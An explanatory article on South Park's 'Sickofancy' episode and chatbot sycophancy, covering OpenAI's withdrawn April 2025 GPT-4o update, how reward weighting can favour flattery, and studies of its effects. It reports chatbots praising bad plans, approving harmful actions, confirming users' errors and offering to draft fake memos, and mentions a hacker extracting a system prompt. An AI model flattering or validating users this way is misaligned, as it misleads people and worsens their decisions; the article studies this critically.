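# South Park's "Sickofancy" and its satire of ChatGPT's flattery

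## The episode and ChatGPT's flattery problem in 2025

*South Park* is an American animated comedy for adults, created by Trey Parker and Matt Stone, which Comedy Central has broadcast since 1997. "Sickofancy", which Parker wrote and directed, is the third episode of its 27th season and first aired on 20 August 2025. Randy Marsh, who runs a failing marijuana farm, asks OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT how to save the business. The chatbot praises every idea he has, which annoys his wife Sharon. The title puns on "sycophancy", the word AI researchers use for this kind of flattery. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to ChatGPT for the same problem four months before the broadcast.

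### What counts as sycophancy

In a chatbot, sycophancy is a tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. A chatbot that writes "good question" before a correct answer is polite rather than sycophantic, and one that calls a sound business plan sound is accurate.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn this into a test in which a reply counts as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering picture of themselves. The reply must move toward that cue. That move must also weaken the reply's judgement, for example by leaving a premise unexamined or omitting a needed warning. A friendly tone alone does not meet the second condition. Sympathy for someone's bad week can meet the first two conditions but not the third,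 in which case it isn't sycophancy.

The test does not require a false statement, which matters for business ideas because nobody can look up the right answer. A reply to a man's hopeless plan could contain no factual error and still meet the test, because it praised the plan without grounds and left out the obvious objection. OpenAI sets a similar standard in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the guidance that when a user asks for a critique, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise".

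Researchers also distinguish praise from agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, use "sycophantic agreement" to describe a model that gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user objects. In the episode, Randy receives excessive praise instead. Agreement is easier to measure because researchers can check the model's answers against a key, and much of the evidence on what causes sycophancy concerns agreement.

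### How training can produce it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes new versions of ChatGPT's model. It starts with a model pre-trained to continue text, using a very large body of writing. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal replies written by people or other models. It learns to produce similar replies, so it will tend to gush if the examples do.

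The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The scores can come from many sources. When they are based on people's judgements of the responses, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI combines several signals, covering whether responses are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behaviour.

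Suppose a user describes a bad business plan and the model produces two answers, one honest and one flattering. The main signal, which tracks quality, scores the honest answer higher. A second signal, which tracks users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, scores the flattering one higher. Which answer scores higher overall can depend on the weight given to each signal.

| Answer | Main signal | User thumbs | Total with 30% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
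|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

When thumbs ratings carry 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, which is higher than the flattering answer's score. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher. The order flips at a weight of three sevenths, about 43%, and above that every round of training pushes the model toward flattery. Changing the weight is enough to cause this, even if the answers and users' tastes stay the same and nobody at the company asks for flattery.

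### The April 2025 update

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for most users from May 2024. OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. The April 2025 update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 25 April mentioned only "subtle changes" to the way the model responds.

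Users found them less subtle. The best-known case, and the closest real counterpart to Randy, is a Reddit user who pitched ChatGPT a business selling literal "shit on a stick", though unlike Randy, the user was joking. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of the reply, in which ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and credited the user with having thought through production, safety and marketing. According to the Reddit post's title, it also advised putting $30,000 into the venture. The exchange clearly meets the three-condition test, since the user offered a plan, ChatGPT embraced it, and it did not seriously consider whether people would buy the product.

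OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, but some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the test results were good, and later called this "the wrong call".

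Accounts differ on how specific that unease was. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Four said that users in the A/B test had preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. If these employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own account suggests, and the metric that outweighed it partly measured how well flattery works.

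OpenAI made the repair in two steps, first changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, late on Sunday 27 April. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports wording that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted. The earlier prompt included the instruction "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". When Willison wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the first line was part of the fix. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, doubted that instructions alone could solve the problem. He told Goldman that a model given such instructions might instead learn "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

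On Monday 28 April OpenAI began rolling GPT-4o back to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours and removed the worst of the flattery, though probably not all of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic.

OpenAI explained the flattery in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and ended up with responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the second, a more exact account on 2 May, it said that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The invented example shows the same mechanism. But OpenAI called this an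 early assessment and published no weights, so outsiders cannot tell how far the balance between reward signals shifted or how much the thumbs signal contributed relative to the other changes. Georgetown Law noted in July that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### Did preference training cause it?

Researchers suspected RLHF of encouraging sycophancy well before April 2025. A 2022 Anthropic study, quoted in DeepLearning.AI's account of the incident, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, warned that the method "may actively incentivize models to retain" sycophancy. In November 2026, Yang, Zehr and colleagues disputed the standard view in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, arguing that most of a model's sycophancy is in place before preference training begins.

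They tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, three small open models (the figures give their size in billions of parameters). The developers of these models publish a saved copy, or checkpoint, from each stage of training, so it is possible to see when a behaviour arrives. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on each checkpoint. One counts how often the model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user pushes back. Another counts how often it sides with an opinion that the user has just stated. The last looks at personal advice and similar open-ended questions, and scores whether the reply validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Randy's conversations are closest to this one, and here are its results, in per cent, where higher means more sycophantic:

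| Model | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the scores had risen by 27 to 35 points. Preference training then changed them by at most four points, and lowered them in two of the three models. Across all nine pairings of model and test, preference training raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 points. The training data also suggest that supervised fine-tuning has the larger effect. Models are trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples, and the two kinds activate the models' internal representation of sycophancy to a broadly similar degree.

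The other two tests complicate this account. On the pushback test, the pre-trained models did worst, and all of them had improved by the end of supervised fine-tuning. On the opinion test, OLMo 3's biggest jump, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. So the paper makes a stronger case that preference training isn't the main cause than it does for any other single cause.

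Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reach a compatible result with far more models. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models, gave each model a ready-made verdict on a moral question, and measured how readily it dropped that verdict under pressure. In most lines, the models already tended to yield before fine-tuning, and later training modestly raised or lowered that tendency. Later training also determined which questions a model yields on, so two models from the same base can give way equally often but on different questions.

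The strongest evidence on the other side comes from one of the same models. Blank and colleagues asked OLMo 3 7B a thousand factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in eleven different ways. It abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. When they reversed the preference labels in the part of the data that mattered most, so that training favoured the previously rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Because they changed the training data directly, this result is hard to explain if preference training has no real influence. But they found a slight fall for Tülu 3 at the same stage, and Yang and colleagues, using a different pushback test, found a rise of only 3.3 points for OLMo 3. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the preference data and on how researchers test for it.

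These findings mostly don't contradict OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues ask where a model's overall level of sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o flattered more than the version before it, when both had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI also said the main reward signal had been "holding sycophancy in check", which implies that the tendency already existed. A model can become sycophantic early in training and then get noticeably worse when a company reweights its rewards late.

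The open models are also a poor stand-in for the April update. Other models wrote the answers in OLMo 3's preference data, and AI judges did much of the ranking, so the data doesn't resemble thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from millions of ChatGPT users. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that models already trained on preferences wrote a sizable part of the supervised examples, so the open models may have picked up human tastes by imitation at that earlier stage. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same stage-by-stage test on GPT-4o.

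The paper does bear on who is to blame. If most of the sycophancy comes from supervised data, then developers' choices about what to train on matter more than users' weakness for compliments. OpenAI's account arguably supports the same conclusion, since users gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but the company decided how much they would count.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that ChatGPT's forum on Reddit filled with complaints almost at once. Some users complained about broken workflows, while others found the new model cold and felt that they had lost a friend.

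OpenAI relented within a day. In a post of 8 August that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. He wrote that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much GPT-4o's traits mattered to people, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. By 12 August, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users.

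On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start". In its release notes, OpenAI distinguishes this from sycophancy, which it defines as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", and reports no increase in sycophancy on its internal tests. That definition is looser than Li and colleagues' because it depends on how the praise feels and omits whether the user deserved it. "Great start" is harmless when the start is decent, but when said to someone about to stake the family farm on a bad idea, it begins to look like the flattery OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

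"Sickofancy" aired five days later. That evening, logged-in free users of ChatGPT got the warmer GPT-5 by default, while paying users could still choose GPT-4o, which stayed available in ChatGPT until February 2026. The dates alone do not show which version, if any, Parker had in mind.

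## How the episode portrays a flattering chatbot

Randy was already talking to a chatbot in the season premiere, which aired on 23 July 2025. After Jesus turns up at the local school, Randy lies in bed and asks an AI app on his phone whether Jesus is supposed to be in schools. He gets the answer he was looking for. With Sharon beside him, he then says how thankful he is to have someone to talk to. CinemaBlend's *Everyone's Talking About South Park's Take On President Trump* singled out the scene and guessed that the app was ChatGPT, which still ran on GPT-4o by default that week. Four weeks later, Parker turned the bedroom joke into the plot of an episode.

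### From the raid to the sale of the farm

The trouble in "Sickofancy" starts when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents raid Tegridy Farms and take away the workers. "My marijuana business is failing again," Randy tells his family, as Bloom (2025) quotes him in *'South Park' Weighs in on Cannabis Rescheduling in Raucous Episode*. He may have to sell the farm. Sharon answers that the family has always supported him, but that it was his dream and not theirs. Randy suggests that they talk to someone about their marriage, then consults ChatGPT instead of a counsellor.

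The chatbot praises whatever Randy proposes, and Sharon points out that it would do the same for any idea. According to TheWrap's recap, *‘South Park’: Tim Cook and More Oligarchs Suck Up to Trump*, she calls it a "sycophant machine" and accuses Randy of letting it push him into the wrong decisions. She is right, but Randy still turns the farm into Techridy, an "AI-powered marijuana platform for global solutions" with a planned staff of Randy, Towelie (a talking towel and the last remaining employee), ChatGPT and "one Mexican".

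Accounts differ on whose idea this was. Bloom writes that the bot's female voice tells Randy to change the name, and France (2025), in *‘South Park’s’ latest episode takes aim at federal takeover of DC police*, also credits the app with the plan. In TheWrap's account, Randy transforms the farm with the AI's help. The difference matters a little because thinking up a bad plan makes the bot a poor adviser, but it is a sycophant in the strict sense if it applauds a bad plan that Randy came up with himself. ChatGPT may well do both in this episode.

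Randy and Towelie then start inhaling small doses of ketamine, an anaesthetic, from a nasal spray because Randy believes that tech companies do the same. The Daily Beast's *‘South Park’ Trolls Elon Musk With X Post About Ketamine* says that overusing ChatGPT convinces Randy he needs the drug to take the business "to the next level". Bloom's transcription mistakenly has Randy boast of "microdosing ChatGPT". Both the spray and the app make him feel sharper while his judgement gets worse. He records commercials and holds press conferences, which Mediaite's *South Park Trolls Trump’s DC Takeover in Latest Episode* describes as offering popular buzzwords but no real direction for the company.

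ChatGPT handles some individual tasks competently. Randy and Towelie use it to talk an ICE officer into letting them enter a detention centre, presumably to find their one worker. Randy then decides that the federal government must reclassify marijuana, which is still illegal in many states. According to TheWrap, he uses ChatGPT to get Towelie into the White House, secure a gift for President Trump and schedule a meeting. These tasks all serve a hopeless plan, but only Sharon tells Randy so, and ChatGPT's help takes him further into it.

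At the White House, Towelie delivers a hologram in which Randy, high on ketamine, begs for help with the law and offers Towelie as a gift. SlashFilm's *South Park Twists A Beloved Star Wars Movie Moment* traces the scene to *Return of the Jedi*, where Luke Skywalker's hologram gives two droids to the gangster Jabba the Hutt. Luke comes back for his droids, whereas Randy, in his haze, forgets that he has given Towelie away. Trump ignores the request and keeps Towelie for sexual use.

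Techridy leaves Randy deeper in debt. The family sells the farm and moves back to town, and only Randy seems to mind. In the closing scene, Satan, who is Trump's lover this season, finds Towelie worn out in a White House bathroom and tells him there is no escape.

### How the praise works on Randy

Parker hardly exaggerates the bot's lines. It responds enthusiastically to a proposal to sell salads made of french fries and predicts success. This is more restrained than ChatGPT's real reply to the "shit on a stick" pitch. Most satire exaggerates a fault to make it visible, but Parker gets the joke from ChatGPT's ordinary manner by pairing it with an idea that every viewer can judge at once.

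The fries also make Sharon's objection concrete. If the bot would praise any plan, Randy can't learn from its praise whether Techridy is a good business. He treats the compliments as a second opinion anyway, and each one encourages him to try something bolder. He renames a farm that has no workers, declares it a technology company, takes the drug he associates with technology companies and finally tries to change federal law. Constant praise is enough to keep this going, even if it never gets stronger, because Randy never has to stop and defend one idea before having the next.

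Randy arguably needs no encouragement. SlashFilm dates the Tegridy Farms storyline to season 22, years before ChatGPT existed, and The A.V. Club's *South Park shifts its aim to Trump's billionaire techbro ass-kissers* calls him the show's "most persistently stupid man". He would probably have ruined the farm without the bot. The episode therefore works better as an illustration of a reckless person losing his last restraint than of a sensible person being led astray. Sharon had restrained Randy, though not very effectively, and the bot gives him a reason to discount her.

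ChatGPT also takes Sharon's place as Randy's confidant. Italiano's *The Brutal Depiction Of ChatGPT On ‘South Park’* describes Randy lying in bed at night and talking to ChatGPT the way he should be talking to his wife. Sharon lives on the farm and will share the debts, so she has reasons to discourage him. The bot loses nothing if Techridy fails, which is partly why its approval is pleasant. The premiere had a smaller version of this, in which Randy confided in the app and Sharon overheard.

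Satan is a more sympathetic user than Randy. Trump treats him badly, and he turns to ChatGPT for help, which TheWrap describes as plotting an escape. Like Sharon, he has a partner who won't listen to him, whereas Randy uses the bot to avoid listening to her. Satan needs help and isn't looking for compliments. Whatever the bot advises, he is still in the White House when the episode ends. His scenes also extend the satire beyond silly entrepreneurs. SlashFilm lists romance, therapy and business plans as the uses of ChatGPT that the episode mocks.

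### The queue at the White House

Trump meanwhile receives a line of visitors. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, tells him that his "ideas for the tech industry are so innovative", assures him that he does not have a small penis and gives him a gift. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta brings a jewel-encrusted virtual-reality headset. TheWrap also identifies the Emir of Qatar and Ashley Moody, a Republican senator. BroBible lists Jeff Bezos too, whom the animators draw as a supervillain with a mutated brain.

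The first half of Cook's speech resembles the flattery Randy gets from the chatbot on his phone. The second half is a reassurance that every visitor has to give, and viewers of the premiere know it is false. Because everyone in the queue says it, it is as uninformative as the bot's enthusiasm for french-fry salad. Parker barely exaggerates here either. SlashFilm notes that Cook's present resembles a gold one he had given Trump in real life, and The A.V. Club found the portraits of Cook and Zuckerberg "only very mild caricatures". The title applies to both plots, since in each a powerful or self-important man hears only agreement.

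Unlike ChatGPT, the visitors want something in return for their flattery. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Relax, Guy!* (2025) describes their conduct as "bribery-like", an attempt to win favour and influence policy. A president can guess what a chief executive who brings a gold ornament wants. ChatGPT asks Randy for nothing, which makes its praise look more sincere than Cook's and perhaps harder to resist.

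Randy is flattered at home and tries to flatter in Washington, having realised that a business like his now needs to give the president presents. He does it badly. Trump accepts the gift but grants nothing in return, and Towelie suffers for it. If the queue represents how influence works, Randy has copied the method of far richer men without having anything to bargain with afterwards.

Reviewers disagreed about which plot was the main one. Associated Press' *‘South Park’ skewers Trump’s DC police takeover* (2025) says the episode "primarily satirized artificial intelligence", while The A.V. Club puts the executives first and treats ChatGPT as a wider background theme. The A.V. Club also suggests that the two plots are linked through Elon Musk, who is missing from the queue. It argues that Randy, who has a ketamine habit and bankrupts his family with a series of short-sighted schemes, could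 be Musk's stand-in. The ketamine jokes plausibly refer to Musk, since he has spoken publicly about taking small amounts of the drug and the show's official account on X, which he owns, later posted Randy's line about it. There is no comparable evidence linking him to Randy's dependence on ChatGPT.

### Sharon borrows the voice

Sharon has already told Randy the truth plainly, without effect, when she finds him in a ketamine stupor. This time she gets his attention by adopting ChatGPT's vocabulary and cadence, as Italiano describes it. Randy confesses that he has failed to change the company and that they must sell the farm to pay their debts. She agrees to sell it for him. Having realised that he should stop using the app, he hands her his phone, and she tells ChatGPT, "Fuck you, bitch!"

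One interpretation is that Randy now responds only to flattery. Sharon was right to call the app a sycophant machine, but her tone mattered more to him than what she said. On this view the ending is bleak, because an honest person has to imitate the machine before her own husband will answer her. Her parting insult fits this reading because she despises the method that worked.

A more hopeful interpretation is that a supportive tone is harmless when the speaker cares about the outcome. Sharon borrows the bot's manner but doesn't approve of everything as it does. She agrees with Randy's correct admission that Techridy has failed, rather than praising the company. By Li and colleagues' test, this is not sycophancy, because she doesn't give up her own judgement to please him. Her kindness may even let Randy say something humiliating aloud.

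Sharon never wanted the farm, and her soothing voice gets her out of it, so she faintly resembles Cook with his gift. But she differs from the courtiers because selling is also the best thing for Randy, who is broke. Her tone may also deserve less credit than it seems to. In TheWrap's version, Randy sobers up and realises how much debt he is in, and a man in that position might have confessed to anyone who was gentle with him.

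The two interpretations are compatible. The first explains why Sharon has to sound like ChatGPT, and the second explains why some good comes of it. What she agrees to better supports the second, more hopeful interpretation, but that interpretation depends on Randy having someone like Sharon, and Satan and Towelie have no one like her.

### The change since "Deep Learning"

*South Park* had already built an episode around ChatGPT. "Deep Learning", the fourth episode of season 26, aired on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after the chatbot's release. *South Park Features ChatGPT as Source and Solution to Life's Problems* (2023) recounts how the schoolboy Clyde introduces Randy's son Stan to the app, which the boys use first to text girls and then for homework. Reason's *South Park's Take on ChatGPT* adds that their teacher, Mr. Garrison, secretly grades papers with AI and swoons over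 affectionate texts from his husband, unaware that AI wrote those too. The school hires a shaman to detect the cheating. Stan finally asks ChatGPT to get everyone out of the mess, and it supplies the episode's ending. ChatGPT shares the writing credit with Parker, and in response Richmond JOLT's *ChatGPT Co-Wrote an Episode of South Park* asks whether such tools might replace Hollywood's writers.

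In "Deep Learning", people use ChatGPT to fool each other, whereas Randy uses it in "Sickofancy" to fool himself. The earlier episode slightly anticipates the later one. According to TV Tropes, a message the bot writes for Stan to comfort his girlfriend, Wendy, falsely claims that the incident that upset her had happened to him too. The bot had produced whatever would sound most sympathetic. In "Sickofancy", two years later, Randy gets such messages directly from the bot and fails to notice that they are empty.

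The two episodes also place the blame differently. In "Deep Learning", Stan gives a speech against the big technology companies that packaged AI and made money from it. The detailed recaps of "Sickofancy" by TheWrap, SlashFilm and The A.V. Club describe no equivalent, and they mention no character explaining why ChatGPT flatters or who built it to behave that way. All three could have left out a passing line, but probably not a plot point. The link to OpenAI's own use of the word "sycophantic" comes from Dexerto's *Did South Park use AI?*, not from the episode. A viewer who hadn't heard about the GPT-4o rollback in April could watch Randy's collapse and conclude that chatbots are flattering by nature.

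No character asks what a company might gain from a chatbot that flatters Randy, and Sharon directs her anger at the phone. This is odd in an episode with so many technology executives. Cook, Zuckerberg and Bezos all appear, but Parker mocks them for what they bring Trump and mostly leaves their products alone. None of the recaps mentions anyone from OpenAI in the queue. The White House scenes could have supplied a motive, since everyone in them flatters to get something.

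## How closely the portrayal matches measured chatbot behaviour

Randy's story implies four things about real chatbots: they praise bad ideas, people like and trust the praise, it harms users' dealings with other people, and it leads users to make worse decisions. Researchers have measured all four, though mostly using quarrels, requests for advice and technical exercises rather than business plans.

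### Praise for bad ideas

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the replies of 11 chatbot models with human judgements. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. They added 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the consensus was that the poster was in the wrong. They also used 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible behaviour, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document. For the advice requests and the harmful statements, they calculated how often a model approved of the user's actions or plans, counting only replies that took a clear stance.

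The models approved of 47% of the harmful actions and sided with 51% of the condemned Reddit authors. One of those authors had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A human commenter replied that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the author's intention to clean up "commendable". That praise is about as silly as the praise for french-fry salad in the episode. But the models had to choose between two verdicts on these posts, and choosing at random would also have cleared half the authors. The 51% result therefore shows that the models judged these quarrels poorly, but not necessarily that they favoured the user. When the models could answer freely, they sided with 56% of the authors.

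The advice requests are better evidence of a lean towards approval, and they also show that the study's best-known figure, 49, is a difference in percentage points. Some press reports have given it that way, but the abstract says that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeated it in that form in *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do*. The study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the counts for each model. Human advisers approved in 39% of their clear replies and the models in 87% on average, a gap of 48 points. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did, whereas a 49% increase would have taken them only to 58%. The 49 is probably the average of the results for the three collections (48, 51 and 47),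 although the harmful statements had no human replies to compare.

More than half of every model's replies to the advice requests took no clear stance, so these rates leave out a lot. The preprint's counts also allow a stricter measure, approvals as a share of all replies:

| Adviser | Advice requests: approvals among clear replies | Advice requests: approvals among all replies | Harmful statements: approvals among clear replies | Harmful statements: approvals among all replies |
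|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 12% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 18% | 29% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 28% | 25% | 9% |

By the stricter measure, GPT-4o openly approved of the user in about one in five advice replies, compared with one in eight for people. This is a real difference, but GPT-4o was far from approving of everything. Some of the remaining replies helped with the request without questioning it, much as ChatGPT helps Randy get Towelie into the White House. GPT-5 approved more often than GPT-4o on everyday matters and much less often on harmful ones.

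The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, close to the time of the broadcast. They used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results describe ordinary chatbots and not the update that OpenAI withdrew. But the study concerns personal conflicts and private life, not business plans. Only 3% of the harmful statements involve financial irresponsibility, and the examples are of matters such as avoiding a landlord. A model that defends leaving rubbish in a tree might plausibly also defend Techridy, but Cheng and colleagues did not test that.

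### What the praise does to people

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts describing behaviour that Reddit users had condemned but GPT-4o had judged acceptable. In one post, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either approved of the behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as either reasonable or unreasonable.

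Participants who received approval felt more certain that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in the real ones. In the live chats about real conflicts, which come closest to Randy's conversations, the effects were about one point on a seven-point scale for certainty and half a point for making amends. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

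Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source 6% to 9% more in the two experiments that report percentages, and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. In the live chats, flattered participants were about as likely as the others to volunteer that the bot was objective or unbiased (7% and 8%). Randy makes the same mistake when he treats ChatGPT's compliments as a second opinion.

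These effects are hard to interpret because the study had no neutral chatbot (the researchers found that "neutral" replies often came across as approval). It compared a bot that always took the user's side with one that always took the other side, so some of the gap may come from criticism lowering people's certainty rather than from flattery raising it. Participants' preference for the flattering bot is also less surprising given that the other bot called their conduct unjustified for eight rounds. The researchers measured intentions straight after one conversation, so the results don't show how many participants later apologised, or whether months of flattery would have a larger effect.

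In one experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the replies and found that a warm, friendly style changed neither participants' certainty nor their willingness to make amends. The effect depended on whose side the reply took. This favours the hopeful interpretation of the ending, in which Sharon can safely borrow ChatGPT's manner because she doesn't borrow its judgement. In another experiment, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the approval influenced them equally either way. Randy is unusual in preferring the app to a human, though the supposed human in the experiment was a stranger, whereas Sharon is his wife and has a history of being right about the farm.

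In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the approving bot's messages invited the user to consider the other person's perspective, while the critical bot did so far more often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this neglect of the other person may explain why people became less willing to make peace. The pattern fits Randy, who discusses his plans with ChatGPT at night while Sharon, who has the best objection to them, lies next to him.

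### Worse decisions

The closest evidence on whether sycophantic chatbots lead people to make worse choices, and not only to feel more certain, comes from a small laboratory study. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, one that predicts people's income and one that predicts the quality of wine. Each program contained four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with a chatbot's help. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other, in varying order, without being told that the two differed.

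Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Another copy of the model, which had the solutions, identified the student's mistaken beliefs and passed this information on. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to go along with those beliefs. They gave the corrective one no extra instruction, and it generally corrected students anyway. So an ordinary model does not have to flatter when it has the relevant facts, but Randy's ChatGPT is not given a list of Techridy's flaws.

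With the corrective chatbot, students closed 49.3% of the gap in accuracy between the broken program and a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed 4.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally often, but the sycophantic one confirmed their mistakes, and they then spent their time on useless fixes. It approved one student's mistaken idea and supplied irrelevant code, and the student used several more turns trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

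This is quite close to what happens to Randy, who knows little about technology companies and keeps executing the plan instead of questioning it. Like Randy, most of the students missed the problem. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and some blamed its poor advice on their own badly worded questions. However, their ratings complicate the idea that people prefer flattery. They found the two chatbots equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and rated the corrective one higher for suggesting alternatives. Bo and colleagues varied only agreement, not lavish praise, so perhaps people grow fond of a bad adviser only when it compliments them.

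The experiment had only 24 students, and their individual results varied widely. The sycophantic chatbot was designed to be that way, so the experiment measures the harm such behaviour does, not how often it occurs. Correction also did not always work. One student rejected an accurate warning and later judged the chatbot unreliable for giving it. Randy might well have reacted the same way to an honest ChatGPT, since he ignores his wife when she is honest with him.

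### Newer models

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, each 20 turns long. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Half of the conversations took place on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. The rest went through the API, the connection that software developers use. Two human graders scored every reply for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as overt praise or harmful advice.

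On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and praised the user more often than it pushed back. Some of GPT-4o's replies went well beyond praise. In a conversation about vaccines, it offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo, and then a fake official denial to go with it. Randy's decline follows the same pattern, as each answer leads to another project. A test of single replies would not detect this pattern.

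These conversations used simulated users and only 14 opening messages, and the graders agreed with each other only moderately. Such results also go out of date quickly, so a description of GPT-5 that was fair when "Sickofancy" aired could have been wrong by the end of October. An earlier test put the same openings to GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, around the time of the broadcast, and found roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues found the reverse under the same model name.

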